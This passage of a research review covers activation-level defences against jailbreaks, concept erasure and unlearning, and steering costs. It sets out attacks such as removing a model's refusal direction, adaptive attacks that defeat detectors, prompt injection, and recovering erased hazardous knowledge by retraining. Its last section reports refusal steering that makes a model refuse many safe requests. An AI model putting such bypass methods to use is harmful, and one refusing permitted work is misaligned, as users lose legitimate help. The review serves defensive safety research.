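Here h is an activation, u is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and Q and M are each randomly set to 1 or 0. Q determines whether a layer is edited and M whether a particular token in it is edited, so the model can't rely on the direction surviving at any one place. Some training examples also contain the start of a harmful answer, which the model has to abandon and then refuse the request.

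Removing the refusal direction jailbroke Llama 3 8B 92.5 percent of the time before any defensive training, 91.0 percent after LAT, and 0.2 percent after DeepRefusal. Yu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded 53.3 percent of the time before defensive training, but their results aren't comparable with these figures because the two studies edited the activations and judged the answers differently.

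DeepRefusal also resisted the removal of directions it hadn't trained on. Xie and colleagues built two of these with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, one at right angles to the usual refusal direction and one that passes Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter independence test. Removing the first jailbroke the original model 90.6 percent of the time, and removing the second did so 46.8 percent of the time. After training, neither attack ever succeeded. The training seems to have made refusal less dependent on any single direction, which is encouraging because it might only have taught the model to rely on a different one.

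Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but the results were much worse, and attacks that removed the direction succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. They say that the recomputed direction was unstable and often stopped controlling refusal. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' success with recomputation. The recomputed version also failed when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, an attack the fixed version resisted, so that training run may have had a more general problem.

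The results in other languages look better than ReFAT's. For harmful requests in Tamil, French, Marathi, Malayalam and Chinese, Llama 3 8B's attack success rate fell from 20–29 percent to below 1 percent. But these requests were only translated, while ReFAT failed on GCG prompts that pushed the model into an unusual style, so that problem may remain. In English, an attack that hides requests in programming tasks still succeeded 73.5 percent of the time against Mistral 7B.

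Removing the direction more often isn't always better, because it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 20 percent of harmless borderline requests when Xie and colleagues never removed the direction, 28.5 percent when they removed it half the time, which was their preferred setting, and 49.5 percent when they removed it every time.

### Circuit breakers

A model can also fail to give a harmful answer without refusing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents representation rerouting, which fine-tunes a model on harmful text so that its activations for that text no longer resemble the original model's, while keeping its activations for harmless text the same. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the later layers receive activations they can't use, and the answer breaks down, often into gibberish.

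This protects against attacks that suppress refusal, because the defence responds to harmful content rather than to the request. The defence needs examples of harmful text but no refusal direction. The circuit breaker paper contrasts controlling activations in this way with only reading them, where a probe stops the model when it detects harmful content.

Studies disagree about how much circuit breakers interfere with harmless requests. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers wrongly refused 16.5 percent of borderline requests, fewer than with DeepRefusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, reported 49.0 percent for Llama and 83.3 percent for Mistral 7B. The two studies used different samples of questions and different judges. Xie and colleagues also report a large loss in Llama's mathematical ability, but this is probably a copying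 error, because the scores they give match those for Mistral with circuit breakers to two decimal places.

The low attack success rates are a more serious concern. An ordinary test uses attacks that existed before the defence or that make no use of how it works. An adaptive attack targets the particular defence, as a determined attacker would. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes how adaptive attacks have defeated several defences that work on activations, including circuit breakers and one whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

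### Matching the plain request

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start from the fact that models usually refuse a harmful request when someone makes it plainly. If the activations for a disguised request matched those for the plain one at the point where the answer begins, the model should refuse both. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains for this match directly. Its loss is

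L = average of Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer and the last few tokens before the answer, usually about six formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are identical in both prompts, so their activations can differ only because of the text before them. A frozen copy of the original model provides the target. A second term keeps activations on harmless prompts where they were.

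Suppose one of these tokens has activation (4, 1) after the plain request and (1, 1) after the disguised one. We can compute the penalty, 3² + 0² = 9, without knowing which entry represents harm. It reaches zero only if the disguise does not change the activation.

Shah and colleagues trained each of five reasoning models on only about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests and 100 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also trained the models to answer each disguised request with the full response to its plain version, including the reasoning. They tested both defences by training a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

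| Model | No defence, adaptive | ACT, fixed attacks | ACT, adaptive | Output training, fixed attacks | Output training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |

The adaptive test can reveal weaknesses that fixed attacks miss. With output training, Phi-4-reasoning resisted every fixed attack, slightly better than with ACT, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 15.3 percent of requests.

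ACT's result of zero successful attacks on Qwen3-8B is impressive, but it applies to one kind of attacker, a seven-billion-parameter model that practised on 15 requests and had access only to the target's answers. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the defended model's gradients, and they acknowledge that these may succeed. With ACT, a third of requests still got through in Gemma-4. ACT also lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by about 3 to 8 points, and the drop was larger than with output training in every model.

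The same method did worse against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to divert the model from its task. An adaptive attacker still succeeded on 59.3 percent of examples with Qwen3-8B and 96.3 percent with Gemma-4. One possible reason is that ACT can restore a model's strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but an injected instruction may be harmless in itself.

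ACT's refusals also seem to begin before the model reasons. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning in favor of complying, taken from the undefended models. The ACT models still refused at least 98 percent of the time. Most of the models with output training complied, probably because they had learned to produce safe reasoning and a safe answer together.

### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

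Chen and colleagues start from the concern that a defence trained on known jailbreaks might look strong against those but fail against a new type. They trained AlphaSteer, an existing steering method, on Mistral 7B using only GCG prompts. Against PAIR, another type of jailbreak, it scored 38.47 percent on a measure of how harmful the answers are, where lower is better. The score was 7.77 percent when the training included every kind of attack in the test.

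Their own defence uses no jailbreak prompts. It starts with activations from harmful requests that the model refuses, and looks for directions that produce large and consistent changes in later layers when added. Many of these directions turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The results serve as simulated jailbroken activations:

h_simulated = h_refused + R · v

Here v is one of the directions, and R sets how far to move along it. The directions are varied because nobody chooses them to imitate a particular attack.

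The defence itself is a small neural network f that gives every activation a score. Training makes the score high for activations that lead to refusal, nearly flat around harmless ones, and steep around simulated jailbreaks. While the language model runs, the defence repeatedly moves each activation uphill:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. Where the score is flat, the gradient is close to zero and the activation hardly moves. The edit therefore depends on the current activation, whereas a refusal direction would push every prompt the same way. Training alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks that f corrects poorly and improving f on them.

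The defence cut GCG's score against Mistral 7B from 63.34 percent to 7.10 percent. The score rose to 12.55 percent when the attack took the defence into account, and to 15.54 percent when it had access to f itself. The ordinary test therefore overstated the protection, since the highest adaptive score was more than twice as high, but that score was still about three-quarters lower than without the defence. Chen and colleagues ran this adaptive test on only one model and with only one family of attacks.

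The defended Mistral wrongly refused 20.7 percent of borderline questions, up from 1.7 percent without the defence. With LAT, the rate was 32.3 percent. Chen and colleagues trained their defence on 500 questions from the same benchmark, which may explain part of its advantage over LAT.

### Does a defence need a located concept?

ACT doesn't need a refusal direction. It trains on pairs of prompts, without any reference to refusal or harm. Chen and colleagues' method needs labels for which activations lead to refusal, but it doesn't assume that refusal lies along a direction. These two 2026 defences, which have the most encouraging results against adaptive attacks, therefore use the refusal direction less than ReFAT did in 2024.

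However, a direction appeared after ACT's training. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the tokens used in training. In Qwen3-8B, adding enough of this difference to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply with most of them. Adding a moderate amount caused almost no refusals of harmless requests. The effect was less clear-cut in some other models.

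Interpretability thus helped explain the defence after the fact and exposed a weakness. If one direction provides much of the protection, anyone with the model's weights may be able to remove that direction. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train models to withstand this attack, so locating the concept may matter most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and edit. For a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts, ACT's approach looks more promising.

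Knowing the refusal direction can also help detect jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar built a detector that measures how closely a prompt's activations align with this direction at several layers and tokens. It flags prompts whose pattern of 15 measurements is unusual. An attacker must weaken refusal enough to get an answer while making the prompt look harmless at every point measured, and these goals conflict. Their strongest adaptive attack, with full knowledge of the detector, succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents another detector that follows activations through the layers. Adaptive attacks against it both succeeded and escaped detection at most 19 percent of the time, compared with an average of 74 percent against earlier defences.

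Directions can transfer between kinds of attack too. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds a direction that separates successful jailbreaks from refusals in models that take images as well as text. Removing the shift in the model's representations along a direction taken from one dataset lowered the attack success rate on a second dataset from 84.9 to 13.2 percent, and on a third from 49.8 to 20.5 percent. These attacks were fixed, so an attack adapted to this defense might succeed more often.

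None of these studies compares ReFAT or DeepRefusal with ACT and simulated jailbreaks on the same model against the same adaptive attacker. ReFAT's tests included attacks that search for prompts against a particular model, but those attacks did not exploit how ReFAT works. A fair comparison would also include attacks that edit the activations directly, where the methods that locate refusal should have their greatest advantage.

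## Is the concept gone after the edit, or only hidden?

A defence that depends on one direction can fail if somebody removes that direction. Edits that remove a concept have the opposite problem. The concept may come back, depending on what the edit left behind.

An early warning came from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in older language systems. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of embeddings that other researchers had made to reduce gender bias. One method set every gender-neutral word's position along a gender direction to zero. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single entry, which users could delete. Both teams measured bias by a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he", and by that measure both had removed most of it.

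Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the most gender bias in the original embeddings, 500 biased towards each gender, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5 percent of the time after the first method and 85.6 percent after the second, compared with almost 100 percent in unaltered embeddings. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others, with 88.9 percent accuracy after the first method and 96.5 percent after the second.

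Methods meant to remove gender bias from word embeddings change how close a word is to "he" and "she" but barely change how close it is to most other words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier that learns to score résumés lower for containing one of these words will tend to do the same for the others.

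Some of this grouping probably reflects topic more than gender. The most male-biased words include "rookie", "training camp" and "teammates", so the algorithm may partly have separated sport from family and clothing. An employer's classifier could still use sport as a stand-in for gender. The result doesn't contradict the proofs about linear erasure, because the two methods targeted a direction defined by pairs of gendered words and didn't make the average embeddings of male-biased and female-biased words equal. The clustering algorithm separates its two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have separated them too.

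### When a probe guides the removal

A probe can also mislead researchers about what to remove. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that when a concept is correlated with the task, a probe may use unrelated features even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose an activation has one entry for gender, positive for women, and one for profession, positive for nurses. Female nurses are at (1, 1), male surgeons at (−1, −1), female surgeons at (3, −1) and male nurses at (−3, 1). The first entry alone identifies everyone's gender. But a classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between women and men will give both entries equal weight, because that increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest person from 1 to 1.41.

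INLP, the method that repeatedly projects out a probe's weights, would then remove the direction (1, 1). This moves female nurses and male surgeons to (0, 0), female surgeons to (2, −2), and male nurses to (−2, 2). Before the edit, a profession classifier that reads only the second entry ignored gender. Now it gives male nurses a score of 2 and female nurses a score of 0, so the edit has made it unfair.

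Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They trained classifiers that did not use an unwanted concept and then applied INLP to remove it, which should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted concept was the sentence's length. The two labels agreed 80 percent of the time in the data used for INLP. When the researchers stopped INLP as accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. Running INLP for longer reduced accuracy to chance.

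Correlation also makes a probe's accuracy hard to interpret after an edit. If profession correctly predicts gender for 80 percent of people, a probe can reach 80 percent accuracy on gender from profession alone. That accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the activations still contain a separate trace of gender. When Kumar and colleagues trained models to lower a probe's accuracy at predicting a concept, the accuracy on one dataset stopped falling at about the level the correlation predicts, but the models still relied on the concept.

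They recommend measuring this reliance directly, with a spuriousness score:

spuriousness = |1 − A_edited / A_clean|

Both accuracies come from cases where the usual correlation fails, such as male nurses and female surgeons. A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier that does not use the concept. If A_clean is 90 percent and the edited classifier's accuracy is 72 percent, the score is 0.2.

The proofs cover INLP and training against a probe, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that other probe-based methods fail in similar ways. LEACE and the difference in means need no trained probe, but the directions they remove can still include correlated features.

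### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence that a concept is gone is that the model stops giving biased answers or stops answering questions about a topic. The concept may be absent, but a later layer may instead be cancelling it, or the concept may be too weak to change the answers to the test prompts. Gonen and Goldberg's embeddings had passed this kind of test, since they scored close to zero on the chosen measure of bias.

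A linear probe's failure is better evidence that the concept is gone than a change in the model's output, because researchers train probes to find information whether or not it affects the output. LEACE guarantees that linear probes fail at the edited layer, but groups with equal average activations can still differ in ways that only a nonlinear probe can detect. A nonlinear probe's failure is therefore stronger evidence that the concept is gone.

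All probes read only the activations that the current model produces on the chosen texts, so they can miss knowledge that remains in weights those texts no longer use. Further training can adjust every layer at once and reconnect that knowledge to the output. If the behaviour does not return even after further training, that is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence that the concept is gone.

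A model that regains knowledge during retraining may have learned it again rather than recovered it. To tell which happened, researchers can retrain an edited model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. Relearning one athlete's sport shouldn't reveal another's, so any improvement on the second half suggests that the knowledge had survived the edit. This test works less well for gender or race, which a model can relearn from almost any text.

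The order is only a rough guide. A behaviour may not return after one round of retraining even when a good probe can still detect the concept.

Failed probes can't prove that a concept is gone, however many are tried. If it were completely gone, the activations would have the same distribution whatever the concept's value, so no calculation on them could predict that value better than chance. But an experiment tries only a few kinds of calculation, with limited data. Any remaining information may be too faint to detect with that much data, or in a form that those probes can't learn. A single probe that reliably succeeds on new examples proves that the information is there, while failures only make its presence less likely. The same is true of failed attempts to recover the concept by retraining, since a different dataset or a longer run might succeed.

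### Later layers can compensate

An edit can also lose some of its effect immediately, without any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit of the model's answer fell. They compared this drop with the layer's direct effect, the amount the layer itself adds to that logit.

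For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose information they may need. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but did so less after the ablation. At middle layers, these reactions restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

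Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one word to the next; sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

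Perhaps 30 percent of the repair happens without a backup mechanism. Before calculating its output, a model divides the final activation by a measure of the activation's size. Ablating a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the other components' contributions larger.

These experiments removed whole layers or heads, not a concept such as gender, and measured next-word prediction. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether models restore individual features in the same way. If models do, an edit at one layer would lose part of its effect, and the loss would vary between prompts. This is another reason to edit every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did. Any compensation in their models was too weak to restore the average hiring gaps.

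### A feature hidden by a single number

Language models are too complicated for anyone to trace exactly what happens to a concept after an edit. In September 2026, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the question in a network small enough to trace completely. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

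The input x lists the strengths of 16 artificial features, each absent 90 percent of the time. The encoder E compresses them into four numbers, h. The decoder U and the biases b turn these into 16 estimates, and ReLU replaces any negative estimate with zero.

Sixteen features cannot all have perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional space, so they overlap. Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, opposite directions on the same axis. Together they add e(x_B − x_A) to h, where e is B's direction and x_A and x_B are the strengths of A and B.

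After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, Samanta and colleagues trained it to suppress B by penalizing B's output. They kept the encoder fixed, so only U and b could change. Averaged over 100 networks, the AUROC for detecting B from its output fell to 0.505, almost exactly chance. Restoring only B's bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815.

For example, suppose B's estimate before ReLU is x_B − x_A + b, and suppression has moved b from 0 to −1.2. An input with only B, at strength 0.8, gives −0.4. An input with only A, at the same strength, gives −2. ReLU turns both into zero, so the output is the same for the two inputs. With b back at 0, the estimates are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns them into 0.8 and 0. The suppressed network still computed different values for the two inputs, but both were negative, so ReLU removed the difference.

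A recovery test has to include inputs without the concept, because an output can grow without the concept being recovered. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −0.4 into 0.4 and −2 into 2. The output grew, but it responded more strongly to A than to B, and the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. Similarly, a language model that starts to write at length about a forgotten topic may not have recovered any correct knowledge of it.

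The recovery was partial. At a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, the restored network detected B in 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained it. Other features interfere, and the shared axis makes some inputs indistinguishable. For example, A alone at 0.3 gives the same h as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

The fixed encoder guaranteed that information about B would survive. The new finding is that a single bias can hide that information and later reveal it selectively. This doesn't require A and B to share an axis, since restoring the bias worked about as well when they started at right angles (AUROC 0.811).

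### Removing one direction while keeping another

The shared axis matters for a different question, which is whether a linear edit can delete B without harming A. Let the directions of A and B have length one, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out B shortens A's direction to √(1 − ρ²). If an edit P is to delete B and keep A exactly as it was, then Samanta and colleagues show that

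‖P‖ ≥ 1 / √(1 − ρ²)

‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the edit stretches any activation. The bound arises because only the part of A at right angles to B remains after the deletion, and the edit has to stretch that part back to full length, along with any noise in the same direction. The minimum factor is 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, 2.3 when ρ is 0.9, and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. When A and B lie along the same line, no linear edit can delete B and preserve A.

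In 30 networks with a shared axis, LEACE reduced the AUROC for B to 0.502 but more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover the preservation of other features. Suppressing B's output with the encoder fixed left the error on A unchanged. Hiding a concept can therefore harm other features much less than deleting it, which may be one reason why training so often hides concepts.

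### When the encoder can change

Restoring the bias stopped working when suppression could change the encoder too. When the encoder learned as fast as the decoder, the AUROC after bias restoration was 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching networks with a fixed encoder. The length of B's direction in the encoder shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, so B hardly affected h and restoring the old bias could reveal almost nothing. The AUROC of a linear probe reading B from h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

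The penalty on B's output was not needed to shrink B's direction. Samanta and colleagues took networks that had learned to suppress B with a fixed encoder, and continued training them with the encoder free to change. When they trained only the other 15 outputs, B's direction shrank to a length of 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from every input, its length stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output reduced it to just 0.1756.

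Most of the pressure therefore came from the other outputs. B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution to the four shared numbers acts as noise for them. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers show that

error on the other features = error without B's contribution + (σ² / n) · vᵀHv

Here v is B's direction in the encoder, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how much a contribution along each direction disturbs the other outputs. Halving v reduces the extra error to a quarter, so training keeps shrinking v. Any part of v that doesn't disturb the other outputs stays unchanged.

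B was still present in the networks after suppression. The output no longer showed it and a linear probe failed to detect it, but a nonlinear probe built from decision trees still did, with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. When the researchers added noise equal to a tenth of h's usual size, the AUROC fell to 0.502, so the remaining trace was faint and easy to disturb.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The 16 features are artificial and independent, whereas race and gender are correlated with occupation, place and writing style. If B had helped to predict other features, training would have been more likely to keep it. Restoring the bias also requires a record of its earlier value, which an outsider may not have.

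Small changes to the network changed the results. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. In 30 networks that learned their own encoder, the AUROC rose from 0.540 to 0.658. Samanta and colleagues also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut off every negative value. Suppression then made B's output about 20 times smaller, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851 because the outputs were still in the right order. The researchers don't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

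### Retraining edited language models

Researchers have run retraining tests on language models mainly in work on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Some unlearning methods train all or large parts of the model, while others use interpretability to find which parts hold the knowledge and edit only those parts.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing where to edit, using three models of seven to nine billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research suggested that a model first looks up the sport and adds it to the activation at the athlete's name, and that later components then extract it to form an answer. Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage by training probes at each layer and finding the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They compared this with what they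 call output tracing, which selects the components with the greatest effect on the final answer.

The researchers then trained only the selected components to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. After they retrained the models on the correct sports of half these athletes, models edited by output tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten information about the other half, while models edited at the lookup stage recovered only about 20 percent. Each approach changed the same number of weights, so the number of weights can't explain this difference.

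Other tests had similar results. Edits at the lookup stage carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than with the other approaches. After output-tracing edits, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy. These edits seem to have mostly changed how the model extracts the fact, not the fact itself. They often did no better than training the whole model.

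Fairness edits that rely on attribution or distributed alignment search may leave the model's representation of race intact, because these methods also select for effect on the answer.

However, the retraining result comes from only one task. When Guo and colleagues edited facts about every athlete in a sport, all the models recovered easily, because learning that half of a group plays basketball suggests that the other half does too. With a more varied set of facts, no approach led to much recovery, so this test couldn't distinguish between the approaches.

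### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, removed whole subjects, such as Harry Potter or guns, with a method called PISCES. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Unlike the a values, the v vectors don't depend on the text, so a sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can split the vectors themselves into latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for latents that strongly raise or lower the probability of words related to the subject, and checked them by hand. They then set these latents to a negative value in each vector that strongly contained them, rebuilt the vector, and put it back into the model.

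The researchers compared PISCES with four other methods on 11 subjects in Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. RMU trains a model so that its activations on texts about the subject point in a fixed random direction. ELM trains it to respond to the subject as it would to a harmless alternative. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts in the weights. For the retraining test, the researchers trained each edited model on text about the subject, after removing passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

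| Method | Gemma, after the edit | Gemma, after retraining | Llama, after the edit | Llama, after retraining | Similar subjects after the edit (Gemma, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 | 38.0, 58.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 | 40.1, 77.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 | 53.9, 71.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 | 77.2, 86.7 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 | 84.1, 87.6 |

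The results for Llama show that a model's failure to answer questions about a concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Right after the edit, RMU and PISCES left the model with 8.3 and 7.7 percent of its original accuracy. After retraining, the RMU model had almost all of its accuracy back, while the PISCES model had about two-thirds. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it also destroyed most of the model's knowledge of similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter.

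PISCES's edits clearly last better overall than those of the other methods, but they don't delete the subject. Some of the recovery may be new learning, since text about a subject can help a model work out answers that the text doesn't state. Retraining a model that had never known the subject would show how much of the recovery is new learning. The method also depends on the dictionary, and it worked best for subjects with clear latents, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. It doesn't edit the attention heads, which may also store some knowledge.

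Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, also write their edit into the weights, but they do it by training. They compare texts about hazardous biology or computer security with harmless texts from the same field, and select the latents that are active more often and more strongly on the hazardous ones. The training loss is

L = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

L_unlearn penalises the selected latents on hazardous text. L_retain penalises changes to the activations on harmless text, and L_coherence does the same for a few sentences that explain basic ideas in the field. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the three terms. The latents' labels were again an imperfect guide. One latent selected in Gemma-2 2B was labelled as relating to flowers but also responded to text about how viruses replicate.

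In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 68.3 to 30.9 percent. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent, whereas it fell to 67.8 percent with RMU and 62.2 percent with ELM. CRISP was therefore the more precise edit, but this doesn't show that it deleted the knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues call the method persistent because it can't be undone by switching off an inference-time edit. They tested the model straight after the edit and left open whether someone could deliberately recover the knowledge. The loss also penalises only the selected latents, so the model could in principle keep the knowledge in a form that those latents don't capture.

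Edits guided by located mechanisms can survive retraining better than ordinary unlearning, but only two of these studies provide evidence of this, and both found that some of the removed knowledge returned. Using interpretability isn't enough by itself, as the poor results of output tracing show. Editing the components that supply the knowledge, and not only those that turn it into an answer, seems to help.

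### When hiding is enough

An employer that screens résumés with one fixed model can accept an edit that only hides a concept. The employer controls the weights and can keep the edit switched on, and applicants can't retrain the model. The edited model needs to give equally qualified people the same decision, which the employer can test directly by changing names, colleges and other signals of race or gender. If a probe can still detect race in the activations, race could affect decisions again, but the system may still be treating applicants equally.

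The tests have to be repeated whenever the system changes. Training the model further on the company's past hiring decisions would be especially risky. If those decisions favoured men, any remaining trace of gender would help the model predict them, so training would make the model rely on that trace more.

A public chatbot needs stronger evidence, even though its users can't change the weights either. Some users will search for prompts that bring out hidden knowledge, so the developer should test the chatbot with adaptive attacks as well as ordinary questions.

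Hiding a concept is not enough when other people can build on the model's internals. If a company passes edited activations to another team, that team may train a new classifier on them and recover gender without meaning to. LEACE prevents this only if the new classifier is linear. Edits are even harder to protect once the weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can switch off an inference-time edit or retrain the model. Even after the best of these edits, Llama regained about two-thirds of its original accuracy on the erased subjects. A developer deciding whether to release a model edited to remove dangerous knowledge should therefore assume that the knowledge can return.

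## What do the edits cost, and do simpler methods do as well?

An edit can work as intended and still be a poor choice, because it may damage the model in other ways or a sentence in the prompt may have worked just as well. Much of the evidence on both points comes from experiments in which researchers steer a model by strengthening or weakening sparse autoencoder latents while it runs.

### Biases nobody meant to change

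Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen from a dictionary of millions. The researchers added a multiple of one latent's direction to the model's activations and varied the multiple, called the steering factor, from −20 to 20.

The model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 for all 29 latents. Outside that range the score fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. A test of medical knowledge gave similar results.

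Inside the safe range, the latents often had effects that their labels didn't predict. One was labeled "gender bias awareness" because it responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes, by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent about immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9 points. Anthropic points out that researchers label latents by the texts that activate them, and there is no inherent reason for those texts to match a latent's effect on the output.

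Steering the gender latent raised both biases together, so steering it the other way should lower both, with no trade-off between groups. Shan and Mueller's experiments show a clearer trade-off, in which one gender edit lowered gender bias slightly but raised education bias. Martra and colleagues' race edit likewise made one story less hostile to a Black man and another more hostile to a Latino family. These cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to test an edit on groups it wasn't meant to affect.

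As a side effect, strengthening Anthropic's "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" latent tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias that BBQ measures. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent lowered age bias by 17 percent, disability bias by 7 percent and the overall bias score by about 3 percent, without reducing accuracy.

As with FairSteer, the improvement may come partly from the model giving fewer definite answers, which BBQ often rewards but which wouldn't help in résumé screening. The researchers also tried 29 latents on every bias, so the best ones probably look slightly better than they are.

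### Refusing more of everything

Steering towards refusal had much worse side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model already trained for safety. They asked it for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then set candidates to a high value, one at a time, and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals of 250 sampled prompts.

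In the main experiments they held this latent at 10 or 12 on every token. They compared this with a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering, and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that instruction. WildGuard and XSTest contain both unsafe requests and safe ones that look risky. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

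| | No change | Safety instruction | Attention steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 56.4% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 71.5% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attack success rate | 55.9% | 29.4% | 67.7% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
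| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

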